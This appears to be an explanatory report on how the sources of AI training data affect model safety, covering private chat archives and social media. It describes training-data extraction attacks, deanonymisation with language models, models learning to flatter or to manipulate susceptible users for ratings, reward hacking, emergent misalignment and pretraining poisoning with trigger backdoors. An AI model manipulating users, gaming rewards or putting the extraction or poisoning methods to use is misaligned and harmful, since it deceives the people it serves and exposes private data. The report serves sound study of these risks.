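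| Google's Gemini apps | On for adults unless the user turns it off | 18 months by default, up to three years for chats that human reviewers see | Business accounts in Google Workspace |
| Meta AI | On, with a right to object in the EU but no general switch in the US | No single fixed period | Private messages between people, unless someone shares them with Meta AI |

A preset switch is weak evidence of consent. It records that a user saw a screen and continued, and many people continue without reading. Turning the switch off later stops future use but does not remove anything from a model that has already trained on the chats. OpenAI also says it may train on the whole conversation when a user sends feedback, such as a rating, even if that user has opted out.

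Whether chats are excluded from training depends on the customer's bargaining power. Business plans exclude a company's chats by default under contract, while people using the free service have to find the setting to opt out. A contract can therefore stop an AI provider from training on an employee's messages while the employer is in business, but the same messages can be offered for sale after the company fails.

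Villalobos and colleagues were thinking mainly of personal messages on platforms such as WhatsApp, and their forecast has held up there, since Meta says it does not train on those messages. Developers instead use messages that people send to AI systems and messages that companies own.

Inside the company, chat data is very easy to trace because the provider knows the account, the date, the model version and the user's setting. If such data makes a model less safe, missing records are unlikely to be the reason.

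### What a model can repeat

The most direct risk of training on private text is that the model repeats it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2 to generate a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. More than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text, and some included people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

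Later models also memorise training text, but it is harder to detect. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and sometimes printed training text instead. About $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. Ordinary conversations would have revealed almost none of this text, so a developer could have tested the model normally and concluded that it was safe.

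A model cannot memorise all of its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that small models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that held for the largest K2-Horizon model, its 375 billion parameters could store 1.35 trillion bits, or about 0.09 bits for each of its 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens. That is far too little to memorise the average document, but a random ten-digit phone number takes only about 33 bits, so the model could in principle store about 40 billion of them.

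Whether a model stores a detail depends largely on how often the detail is repeated, and office email repeats a lot of text. If twelve people reply to a message and each reply quotes it, the original appears thirteen times. A signature with a name and mobile number may appear thousands of times. Ordinary deduplication removes identical documents but can miss a paragraph repeated across different ones, so a developer would need to remove quoted messages and signatures before training.

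In 2003, a US regulator released emails from Enron, the energy company that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. A cleaned version with about half a million emails later became part of the Pile, a widely used training set. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested models trained on the Pile. The models could complete some email addresses when given the text that came before them in training, but they were poor at finding a particular person's address from a name alone. Someone looking for any private detail would therefore have had more success than someone looking for a specific person's. However, the models were small, and memorisation increases with model size.

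How a developer uses an archive matters as much as what it contains. In pretraining, the model learns to predict every word of an email. In a reinforcement learning environment, it usually reads the email as part of a task, and training changes the probability of the model's own words. The model may still learn a name by writing it repeatedly in successful attempts, but it is much less likely to memorise the whole message. Google has said it will use Spirit's data to improve its products and AI models, which could involve either kind of training.

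### What de-identification leaves behind

Developers rely on de-identification to keep private details out of the model. The simplest kind finds names, addresses and account numbers and deletes or replaces them. In an archive as large as Spirit's, even a very good program would miss many of them. If one in ten of the archive's 600 million emails and messages contained a personal identifier, and the program cleaned 99% of those, about 600,000 would still contain one.

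Removing every name would not solve the problem either, because ordinary details can identify a person when combined. An email might mention a captain who missed a particular flight after a family funeral. Flight schedules are public, and a former colleague would recognize the captain at once.

The union raised a related point about "referential integrity", which means replacing each name consistently throughout the archive. If a flight attendant becomes Person 4182 in every message, an agent can follow who asked for what and who replied. Those links account for much of the archive's value. But every message then adds clues about Person 4182, and anyone who identifies the attendant from one message can trace them through all the others. Using a new label in each message would protect privacy better but would break up the conversations that buyers pay for.

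Language models have made it easier to infer personal facts and identities from what people write online. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models Reddit users' comments and asked them to infer facts such as location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and it could still infer many of the facts after a commercial tool had anonymised the text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) matched pseudonymous accounts to real people. In one test, their system found up to 68% of the correct matches with 90% of its answers right, while the best older method found almost none.

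Those studies used public posts and profiles, and nobody has publicly tried the same attack on Spirit's records. The assessor's review could also catch problems that an automatic filter misses. Google has promised not to re-identify anyone, but someone who stole the data could still try. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or breaches a dataset like this, somebody finds a way to connect the details.

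### When a broker loses control

A broker or contractor often holds the original archive before a buyer receives a clean version, and each additional holder is another place from which data can leak. Mercor, the losing bidder for Spirit's data, had a breach in spring 2026. It traced the breach to a compromised version of LiteLLM, free software that many businesses use to connect their programs to AI models. Hackers claimed to have taken several terabytes of Mercor's data, and Meta paused its work with the company.

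A complete chain of custody would not have prevented this breach. The records might have shown that Mercor held the data and when it received it, but Mercor was vulnerable through a software supplier that had no role in the data trade. Good records help after a breach, when the company has to work out whose information was exposed and whom to warn.

A breach like this one can hurt the people whose interviews or chat logs are stolen, even if no model ever trains on the files. It does not change the behavior of a model already trained on them. A breach would make a model less safe only if the intruder changed the data before training, and copying files does not do that.

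### Learning from approval

User conversations also contain judgements, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a developer can train the model to produce answers that get more approval. But people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them.

A small example shows how this can tip a model into sycophancy. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.7 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. If approval has weight w, the totals are

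- honest answer: 1 + 0.6w;
- flattering answer: 0.7 + 0.9w.

The honest answer ranks higher when w is below 1, and the flattering one does when w is above 1. A developer could raise w several times without changing the ranking, then reverse it with one more small increase.

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and three days later it began to withdraw it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

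OpenAI's tests did not catch the sycophancy. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but a trial that measures whether users like a model could not reveal that it pleased them too much. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. However, none of the tests that could block a release specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the new version.

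OpenAI's explanation is its own account of its mistake, and it describes several changes made at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. Experiments can isolate that effect better. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and models trained on their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

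Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) went further in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, training models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking tickets. Some models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. In one setup, only 2% of the users were susceptible, and the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly, so an average over all users would hardly have changed.

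They also tried mixing in ordinary safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The 2% figure shows that a model can learn manipulation from a small minority of its users. It is not an estimate of how many people a commercial chatbot would exploit, because simulated users are simpler than real ones.

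This is the best-supported link between private data and worse behaviour, but lost records did not cause the problem. OpenAI knew where the ratings came from, so it could identify the new reward as a likely cause and restore the previous version. Before the release, it had lacked a test for the fault that emerged.

### Bad habits in the archive

Office records contain misconduct as well as work. Employees backdate forms, hide delays from customers and move awkward conversations to the telephone. An agent that practises in such an archive might learn that competent workers do these things, but nobody has published an experiment on whether agents pick up concealment or rule-breaking from real workplace records.

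This concern is worth taking seriously, partly because Anthropic's experiment with reward hacking showed that a model can generalise from one kind of cheating to much wider misbehaviour. A training environment built from real records could also accidentally reward misconduct. If the score depends on whether a customer stops complaining, an agent may learn that reassuring the customer with a lie works as well as giving a refund, and the records may contain examples of how to word the lie.

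The web already contains plenty of fraud and deceit, including the Enron emails, and no one has shown that those emails made a model dishonest. A company archive also contains people who object, correct the record and report mistakes. The privacy terms of the Spirit sale exclude disciplinary and safety records, which may remove some of those examples. A message about breaking a rule could stay in the archive while the disciplinary letter that followed is removed. The exclusion is still right, because the employees' claim to privacy is much stronger than the evidence that the remaining messages would make a model dishonest.

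Researchers could test whether agents pick up dishonest habits from workplace data without using anyone's private records. They could build two versions of an invented company with identical tasks and scoring, have staff in one version routinely hide their errors, and train a copy of the same agent in each. If the agent trained in that version then hid more errors than the other in an unrelated job, developers would have a reason to screen workplace archives for dishonest conduct as well as for names.

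## Social media posts and the open web

Public posts are easier to collect than private records, and there are far more of them. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 500 million posts a day on Twitter, now X. At 30 tokens each, the median in the paper's sample, those posts come to about 5.5 trillion tokens a year, equal to more than a third of K2-Horizon's pretraining text. A large platform's posts could ease a general shortage of text, which an airline's email could never do.

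Developers trained on social media posts long before they worried about running out of data, so finding posts in a training set is not evidence of scarcity. Xing and colleagues calculate that social and other user-generated text made up about 17% of the Pile, a 2020 training set. Since then, platforms have tightened control over who can train on posts, and software now generates much more of the web's text.

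### Terms for training on posts

Meta trains AI models on public posts and comments by adults on Facebook and Instagram. It planned to start in the EU in June 2024, but paused when the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator there, asked it to. That December, the board of EU privacy regulators accepted that a developer can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent, if it weighs them against people's rights. Meta started training on EU posts in May 2025, after a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop it. Users can object, but Meta uses the public posts of adults who don't.

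In 2024, X turned on a similar setting by default so that its sister company, xAI, could train its Grok models on users' posts. The Irish regulator took X to court that August, and X agreed to stop using EU posts it had collected between May and the start of August. In April 2025, the regulator opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training on public EU posts. That year X also reserved its posts for xAI's models by changing its rules to forbid outside software developers from training large models on them, though anyone can still read the posts.

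Reddit sells access to its users' posts. It signed a licence with Google in early 2024, reportedly worth $60 million a year, and another with OpenAI that May. The users agreed only to Reddit's terms, often years before anyone trained a chatbot on their posts.

Reddit sues companies that take posts without a licence. In its case against Anthropic, Reddit relies partly on its user agreement and alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site 100,000 times. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that in September 2026 Judge Trina Thompson found Anthropic bound by that agreement and refused to keep five of Reddit's claims in federal court. If Reddit wins because of the agreement, a website's terms could restrict training even where copyright law allows it.

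Reddit has also sued the AI search company Perplexity and the data scraper SerpApi, alleging that they took its posts from Google's search results (MediaPost, *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi*, 2026). A Manhattan judge let most of the case proceed, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) that the suit threatens everyone's access to public pages. If Reddit's account is right, the posts passed through a search engine and a scraper before reaching an AI company. A user who later deleted a post would have little chance of getting every copy removed.

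### Unknown authors and machine-written pages

Even a platform's complete logs often show only which account wrote a post. For example, University of Zurich researchers used software to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit debating forum over several months, some of them as invented characters such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's members thought they were talking to people until the researchers told the moderators in 2025. A developer that licensed those threads under a valid contract would have been misled about who wrote them.

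Researchers estimate how much of the web is machine-written by running detectors on large samples of pages. Their estimates range from 10% to 74%, mostly because they counted different things.

| Study | Pages sampled | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July 2026 | English pages of any age | Signs of AI writing or editing | About 10% |
| Pew, July 2026 | Pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | Signs of AI writing or editing | 35% |
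| Graphite, to March 2026 | New English articles and lists | Mainly AI-generated | About 50% |
| Stanford and Imperial, to mid-2025 | New websites | AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
| Ahrefs, April 2025 | 900,000 new pages | Any AI-generated text | 74.2% |

The broadest survey is Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026). Pew ran a detector called Open Pangram on nearly 500,000 pages from Common Crawl, dating from 2021 to July 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Pew's overall AI share is low because most of the web is older than ChatGPT. Graphite, a marketing firm, looked only at new articles and lists and found that the AI share rose to 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two, then levelled off, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

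The Stanford and Imperial figure comes from Mahasenan's *35 Percent of the Web is AI generated Now, Stanford-Imperial Study Finds* (2026). The highest figure comes from Ahrefs' *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (2025) and includes pages that people wrote with some help from AI. Ahrefs sells search marketing tools and used its own detector.

Detectors make two kinds of mistake. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of human pages and misses a share m of machine-written ones, a true share p appears as

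p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Graphite averaged three detectors and found that both error rates were below 2%. If the true share is 50%, errors of 2% in each direction cancel out. Graphite's earlier study used a detector that flagged 4.2% of human articles by mistake, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), and gave an estimate 3.3 percentage points higher. Detector errors of this size can't explain the gap between 10% and 50%.

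False alarms matter much more when the share of AI-written pages is small. Pew Research Center found that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably by mistake. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* gives the rates as 9.35% for .com sites, 4.59% for .org, 1.03% for .edu and 0.76% for .gov. The .edu and .gov rates could be entirely false alarms.

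The testers measured these error rates on texts whose origin they thought they knew. A detector may do worse on a new model's writing or on text that a person has revised. The surveys also provide little evidence about social media, because web archives hold few posts from platforms that require a login, and a short post gives a detector little text to analyze.

A developer that crawls the web in 2026 knows less about who wrote the text it collects than it did in 2021, even if its methods haven't changed. Machine-written pages also bring the risks of recursive training, and nobody recorded which models wrote them.

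### Popular posts and "brain rot"

Xing and colleagues tested whether social media posts damage a model that has already finished training. They took a million posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. The engagement definition counted posts as junk if they had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the second definition, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by quality and marked conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasting as junk. It agreed with human reviewers 76% of the time.

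The team further pretrained four models on 1.22 million tokens of either junk or control posts, then briefly instruction-tuned each one. Defining junk by engagement produced the larger effects. Each cell in the table gives the figure for control posts first, then the figure for junk. Higher figures are better for reasoning and long documents, but worse for harmful compliance and psychopathy.

| Model | Science questions with written reasoning | Finding facts in long documents | Compliance with harmful requests | Psychopathy score |
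|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 | 39.7 → 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 43.2 → 44.4 | 0.3 → 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 71.2 → 88.0 | 4.4 → 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 39.0 → 46.4 | 0.8 → 2.1 |

All four models got worse at reasoning, but the alarming personality result comes almost entirely from Llama. Its psychopathy score was 2.2 before the experiment, and training on only the control posts, which were long and unpopular, produced about half of the rise. Training on an equal mix of junk and control posts gave a score of 29.4, lower than control posts alone. The scores come from multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations, and their erratic pattern is weak evidence of a lasting change in character.

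Much of the loss in reasoning came from the junk-trained Llama answering without writing out any reasoning, as it did in about three-quarters of its wrong answers. When GPT-4o-mini pointed out the gaps, Llama filled in most of them over several rounds. Llama's own criticism of its answers did not help.

The team also tested popularity and length separately. Selecting posts only for popularity cut Llama's reasoning score by 16.6 points, while selecting only for shortness cut it by 10. Shortness had the larger effect on harmful compliance, raising it by 28.6 points, compared with 6.4 for popularity. The link between popular posts and unsafe answers is therefore weaker than it appears in the headline result.

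Further training repaired only part of the damage. The team used up to 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk posts, and Llama still scored 17.3 points worse than the original model on reasoning and 17.4 points worse on harmful compliance. But those examples came from Alpaca, a basic public dataset from 2023, and Meta's post-training of Llama was far more extensive. The test doesn't show whether a developer with Meta's resources could have undone the harm.

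A revised version of the paper added a comparison with C4, a set of cleaned web pages. Training on C4 lowered Llama's reasoning score to 66.6, about the same as training on randomly chosen posts (66.8), so part of the decline comes from any further training of this kind. Llama did worse after training on random posts than on C4 at using long documents (76.4 against 90.3) and on harmful compliance (83.1 against 75.2, where higher is worse).

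The experiment is more like a careless update to a finished model than like pretraining. Its three passes over 1.22 million tokens total about one four-millionth of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. The posts had such a large effect because they came last, after Meta's safety training. When the team made each training step ten times smaller, most of the damage disappeared, though the model also learned less from the posts. No one seems to have independently replicated the experiment.

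### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

Filtering out unpleasant posts does not always help. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic pages made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. Filtering for general quality made it worse at recognising toxic text and more likely to write it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, explain why some toxic text might help. A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The team measures the entanglement of concept i by its largest overlap with any other,

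Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. With N concepts in M dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)). For the 12 concepts and four dimensions in the team's toy model, that is 0.43.

Overlap causes side effects when a developer tries to suppress a concept. Suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for medical language. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from medical language. With an overlap of 0.4, the side effect is only 4 units. In the toy model, a rare concept overlapped less with other concepts as the team added more examples of it. If a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may therefore overlap too much with other concepts for a developer to suppress toxicity without also suppressing them.

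To test this on language, the team trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up as much as 25% of the text. The team then tried to reduce toxicity with an instruction in the prompt, or by steering the model away from the toxic direction as it wrote. The table gives toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100, with the prediction loss on ordinary text in brackets.

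| Treatment | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model before steering but less toxic afterward. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and it lost much less of its general ability. The most dramatic figure, 2.6, came with an increase in loss that nearly doubled the model's perplexity.

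The benefit also depends on the tuning method. With preference tuning, 4chan posts lowered toxicity from 38.9 to 27.5, but with supervised fine-tuning they lowered it only from 39.3 to 37.6. Steering became less effective again when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%. The best share may be quite different in a larger model, and Li and colleagues recommend finding it by experiment.

Toxicity here means rude or hateful language, as scored by an automatic tool. A polite model can still deceive its user, and the result doesn't show that adding examples of deception to pretraining would make deception easier to remove. The result undermines the idea that a forum's toxic language makes its posts unsafe to train on, but it doesn't justify using a model trained on 4chan without further training.

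### From a few bad examples to general misbehaviour

Training a model on bad examples in one subject can change its behavior in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws but did not mention them. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. Some answers included praise for tyrants or claims that machines should rule people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

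The wider misbehaviour depended on the text surrounding the insecure code. When the requests in the training data were for insecure code to use in a security class, the model wrote insecure code but did not misbehave more widely. This is probably because secretly sabotaging a user's program suggests a malicious assistant, while helping a teacher does not. Anthropic's experiment with reward hacking gave a similar result when the prompt permitted cheating.

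The experiment differs from pretraining in several ways, so it doesn't show that a few malicious posts could corrupt a model at that stage. All 6,000 answers were bad. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers later varied the share of wrong answers in fine-tuning data. Broad misalignment appeared only once that share reached a threshold, which fell between a quarter and three-quarters depending on the subject. They also reversed the misalignment with little more than a hundred good examples.

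The effect of harmful text also depends on where it appears in training. Fine-tuning examples are presented as the assistant's own replies, so the model learns from them how it should behave. Forum posts in pretraining data come from thousands of strangers, and learning to predict a cruel one does not in itself teach the model to be cruel when it answers as an assistant. Developers also follow pretraining with extensive training on good behaviour, whereas Betley and colleagues tested their models straight after training them on the bad examples.

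Pretraining may still supply the characters that fine-tuning brings out. The OpenAI team traced much of the misbehaviour to a pattern of internal activity that is strongest on quotations from morally dubious people in ordinary text. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Neither study shows what share of posts in pretraining would cause harm, because finding that out requires varying the pretraining text itself.

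### What people write about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did so for one subject, the behaviour of AI systems. The web is full of stories and articles about machines that lie or seize power, and a model told that it is an AI assistant might imitate them. The team trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in midtraining. The models differed in how much they read about AI:

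- one had ordinary web text;
- one had web text from which a word filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about hostile machines;
- one had ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave;
- one had ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match the 2,671 questions that came from articles and kept back the rest, which came from textbooks.

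| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and only the good examples' effect carried over to questions with no matching documents. With two options, a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned one half the time, so 45% and 51% could both come from a model with hardly any preference. The experiment is better evidence that training on good examples gives models a preference for aligned answers than that training on the existing web makes them misaligned.

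Removing text about AI also helped, though less. The filter cut 9.3% of the pretraining text, some of which probably had little to do with AI, and the team repeated other documents to fill the gap, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from removing stories about AI behaving badly.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on examples of bad behaviour may make a model easier to correct, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity. But when the team added the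 bad documents only near the end of training, some of the harm remained after post-training.

Good examples also worked when they were added late. Adding half a billion tokens of them after midtraining reduced misaligned choices to 15.2%, measured after post-training. Spreading about ten times as many tokens throughout training reduced the rate to 13.2%. The models trained on good examples scored two to four points lower on average across seven ability tests. The good examples also did not protect a model from emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned it on narrow bad data.

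These models were too weak to work as agents, so the team could test only their choices in written questions. The post-training data dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking, so pretraining could have a larger effect on those behaviors. A company that trained directly against deception might see a smaller difference. Each model took about 20,000 chip-hours to train, too many for the team to repeat the runs from different starting weights.

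An earlier Anthropic experiment points the same way. *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025) found that training a model on documents saying that Claude cheats made it cheat more, although ordinary post-training removed the most severe cheating. OpenAI's claim that pretraining data improved GPT-6 Astra's alignment is harder to check, because outsiders have no otherwise identical model trained on different text to compare Astra with.

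### Tone, truth, subject and source

Of these properties, the evidence that subject matters is strongest. The good and bad documents in *Alignment Pretraining* came from the same generating models, in the same formats and with equally complete records. They differed in what the AI characters did, and the models trained on them behaved very differently. Most social media posts have nothing to do with AI, so a developer worried about a platform's effect on alignment would learn more from checking how its users write about AI than from counting insults.

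Tone has a smaller and less predictable effect. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) links changes in models' personality scores to the style of their training text. It suggests that the "we" of mathematical writing made one model more agreeable, but this interpretation rests on small differences in scores. In the brain rot experiment, the junk posts were only slightly more toxic than the control posts (0.052 against 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1), so toxicity is unlikely to explain most of the damage, and the posts' brevity is a more likely cause.

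The effect of false posts is the hardest to judge because no one has isolated it in social media text. Xing and colleagues grouped misinformation with clickbait and boasting, and say they cannot separate the effects. Fine-tuning on deliberately wrong answers can cause broad misalignment, but most wrong posts are honest mistakes. On a forum, the next reply often corrects the mistake, but a developer that splits the thread into separate posts loses that correction.

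The source of a post matters only indirectly, because it can give a developer information that helps in choosing which posts to use. In Xing and colleagues' sample, a post's popularity was only weakly related to its quality, but it predicted damage to a model's reasoning better than the post's length did. X and Meta have like counts for every post on their own platforms and can use them to choose posts. A company that bought a scraped copy may have only the text, and would have to identify the same posts from that.

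## Planted documents, filtering and provenance records

People unknown to AI developers write much of the text that crawlers collect, and some of them may want to change how a model behaves. Data poisoning means placing documents in training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a chosen way. Missing provenance records seem most dangerous when someone poisons data, because people who plant documents have a reason to hide their identity and the text's purpose.

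Open web data can be manipulated because people other than a website's owner can often add text to the site. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl and found public comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated planted comments, without posting any on real sites, and ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3's training data. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters. Multiplying these three figures suggests that about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry planted text into a training set. By comparison, Wikipedia, the usual example of a site that anyone can edit, supplies 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 collection.

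The estimate may be too high, since some sites block automated comments in ways the team could not see. Pages with genuine comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters were mostly removing low-quality pages rather than detecting planted text.

### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models would be harder to poison, because the same share of a bigger dataset is more text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. They also varied the amount of clean text and ran each combination three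 times, training 72 models in total.

At every model size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model and 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's compute-optimal training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Under the old assumption that an attacker must control 0.1% of the training text, poisoning the largest model would have taken 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. The result cut that estimate by a factor of about 600. The factor would be greater for frontier models if the pattern continues above 13 billion parameters, but the team did not test any models above that size.

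Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training. They also taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and again the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the training data. The same was true of planted examples when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They did not test whether behaviour planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text weakened the language switching. More complicated behaviours might also need more documents.

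Other kinds of damage do depend on the share of training text that is corrupted. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates a model's general loss of quality to that share. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the share also mattered more than the count when hidden preferences were planted in fine-tuning data. The difference probably arises because a rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training text, so little clean text contradicts what the model learns about it. Far more clean text counteracts planted text about ordinary English or a famous politician.

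### What post-training removes

Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data planted with text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest pretrained model favoured the same company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean data, these figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

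Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The behaviour survived clean post-training, and did so more strongly in larger models, up to 4 billion parameters. This may be because training on ordinary example conversations corrects a bias that shows in ordinary answers but doesn't affect behaviour that those conversations never trigger.

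Ordinary tests can miss both kinds of fault. AIhub (2025) describes a study in which replacing 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to give harmful medical advice, though they scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. An interviewee in Fortune (2025) similarly points out that a model that is slightly less helpful to certain groups is not easy to notice, unlike one that stops responding.

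### Campaigns aimed at training data

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, investigators found that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data rather than to attract readers.

Some of those articles have reached the archives that developers use. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that this will almost certainly skew future models. The evidence doesn't support that much certainty, because 40,000 pages is about one in two million of the addresses in Common Crawl. Although that is 160 times the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues'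 experiments, a model trained on Pravda's account of the war in Ukraine is also trained on many other accounts.

DFRLab could not test whether models had absorbed the Pravda network's articles, because the Llama model it used had training data that ended in December 2023, before the network published most of them. When DFRLab gave the model the opening of an older article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced nothing from that site. So a page's presence in an archive doesn't show that a model trained on it. Completing an article from its opening also doesn't mean that the model would repeat the article's claims when asked about them.

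In January 2026, a group of AI opponents launched a similar effort called Poison Fountain, which is meant to feed crawlers text that will sabotage models. Futurism, citing The Register's source, reports that the group's members work for major US AI companies. Nobody seems to have published measurements of the project's effect. If general damage depends on the share of corrupted text, the project would need far more text than a campaign to plant one narrow behaviour.

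### Live search is a separate route

Many reports of "poisoned" chatbots concern live search. A chatbot with a search tool reads web pages while it answers, so a false page can affect the answer without entering the training data. The company can stop this by blocking the site, but blocking doesn't remove a false claim the model learned in training.

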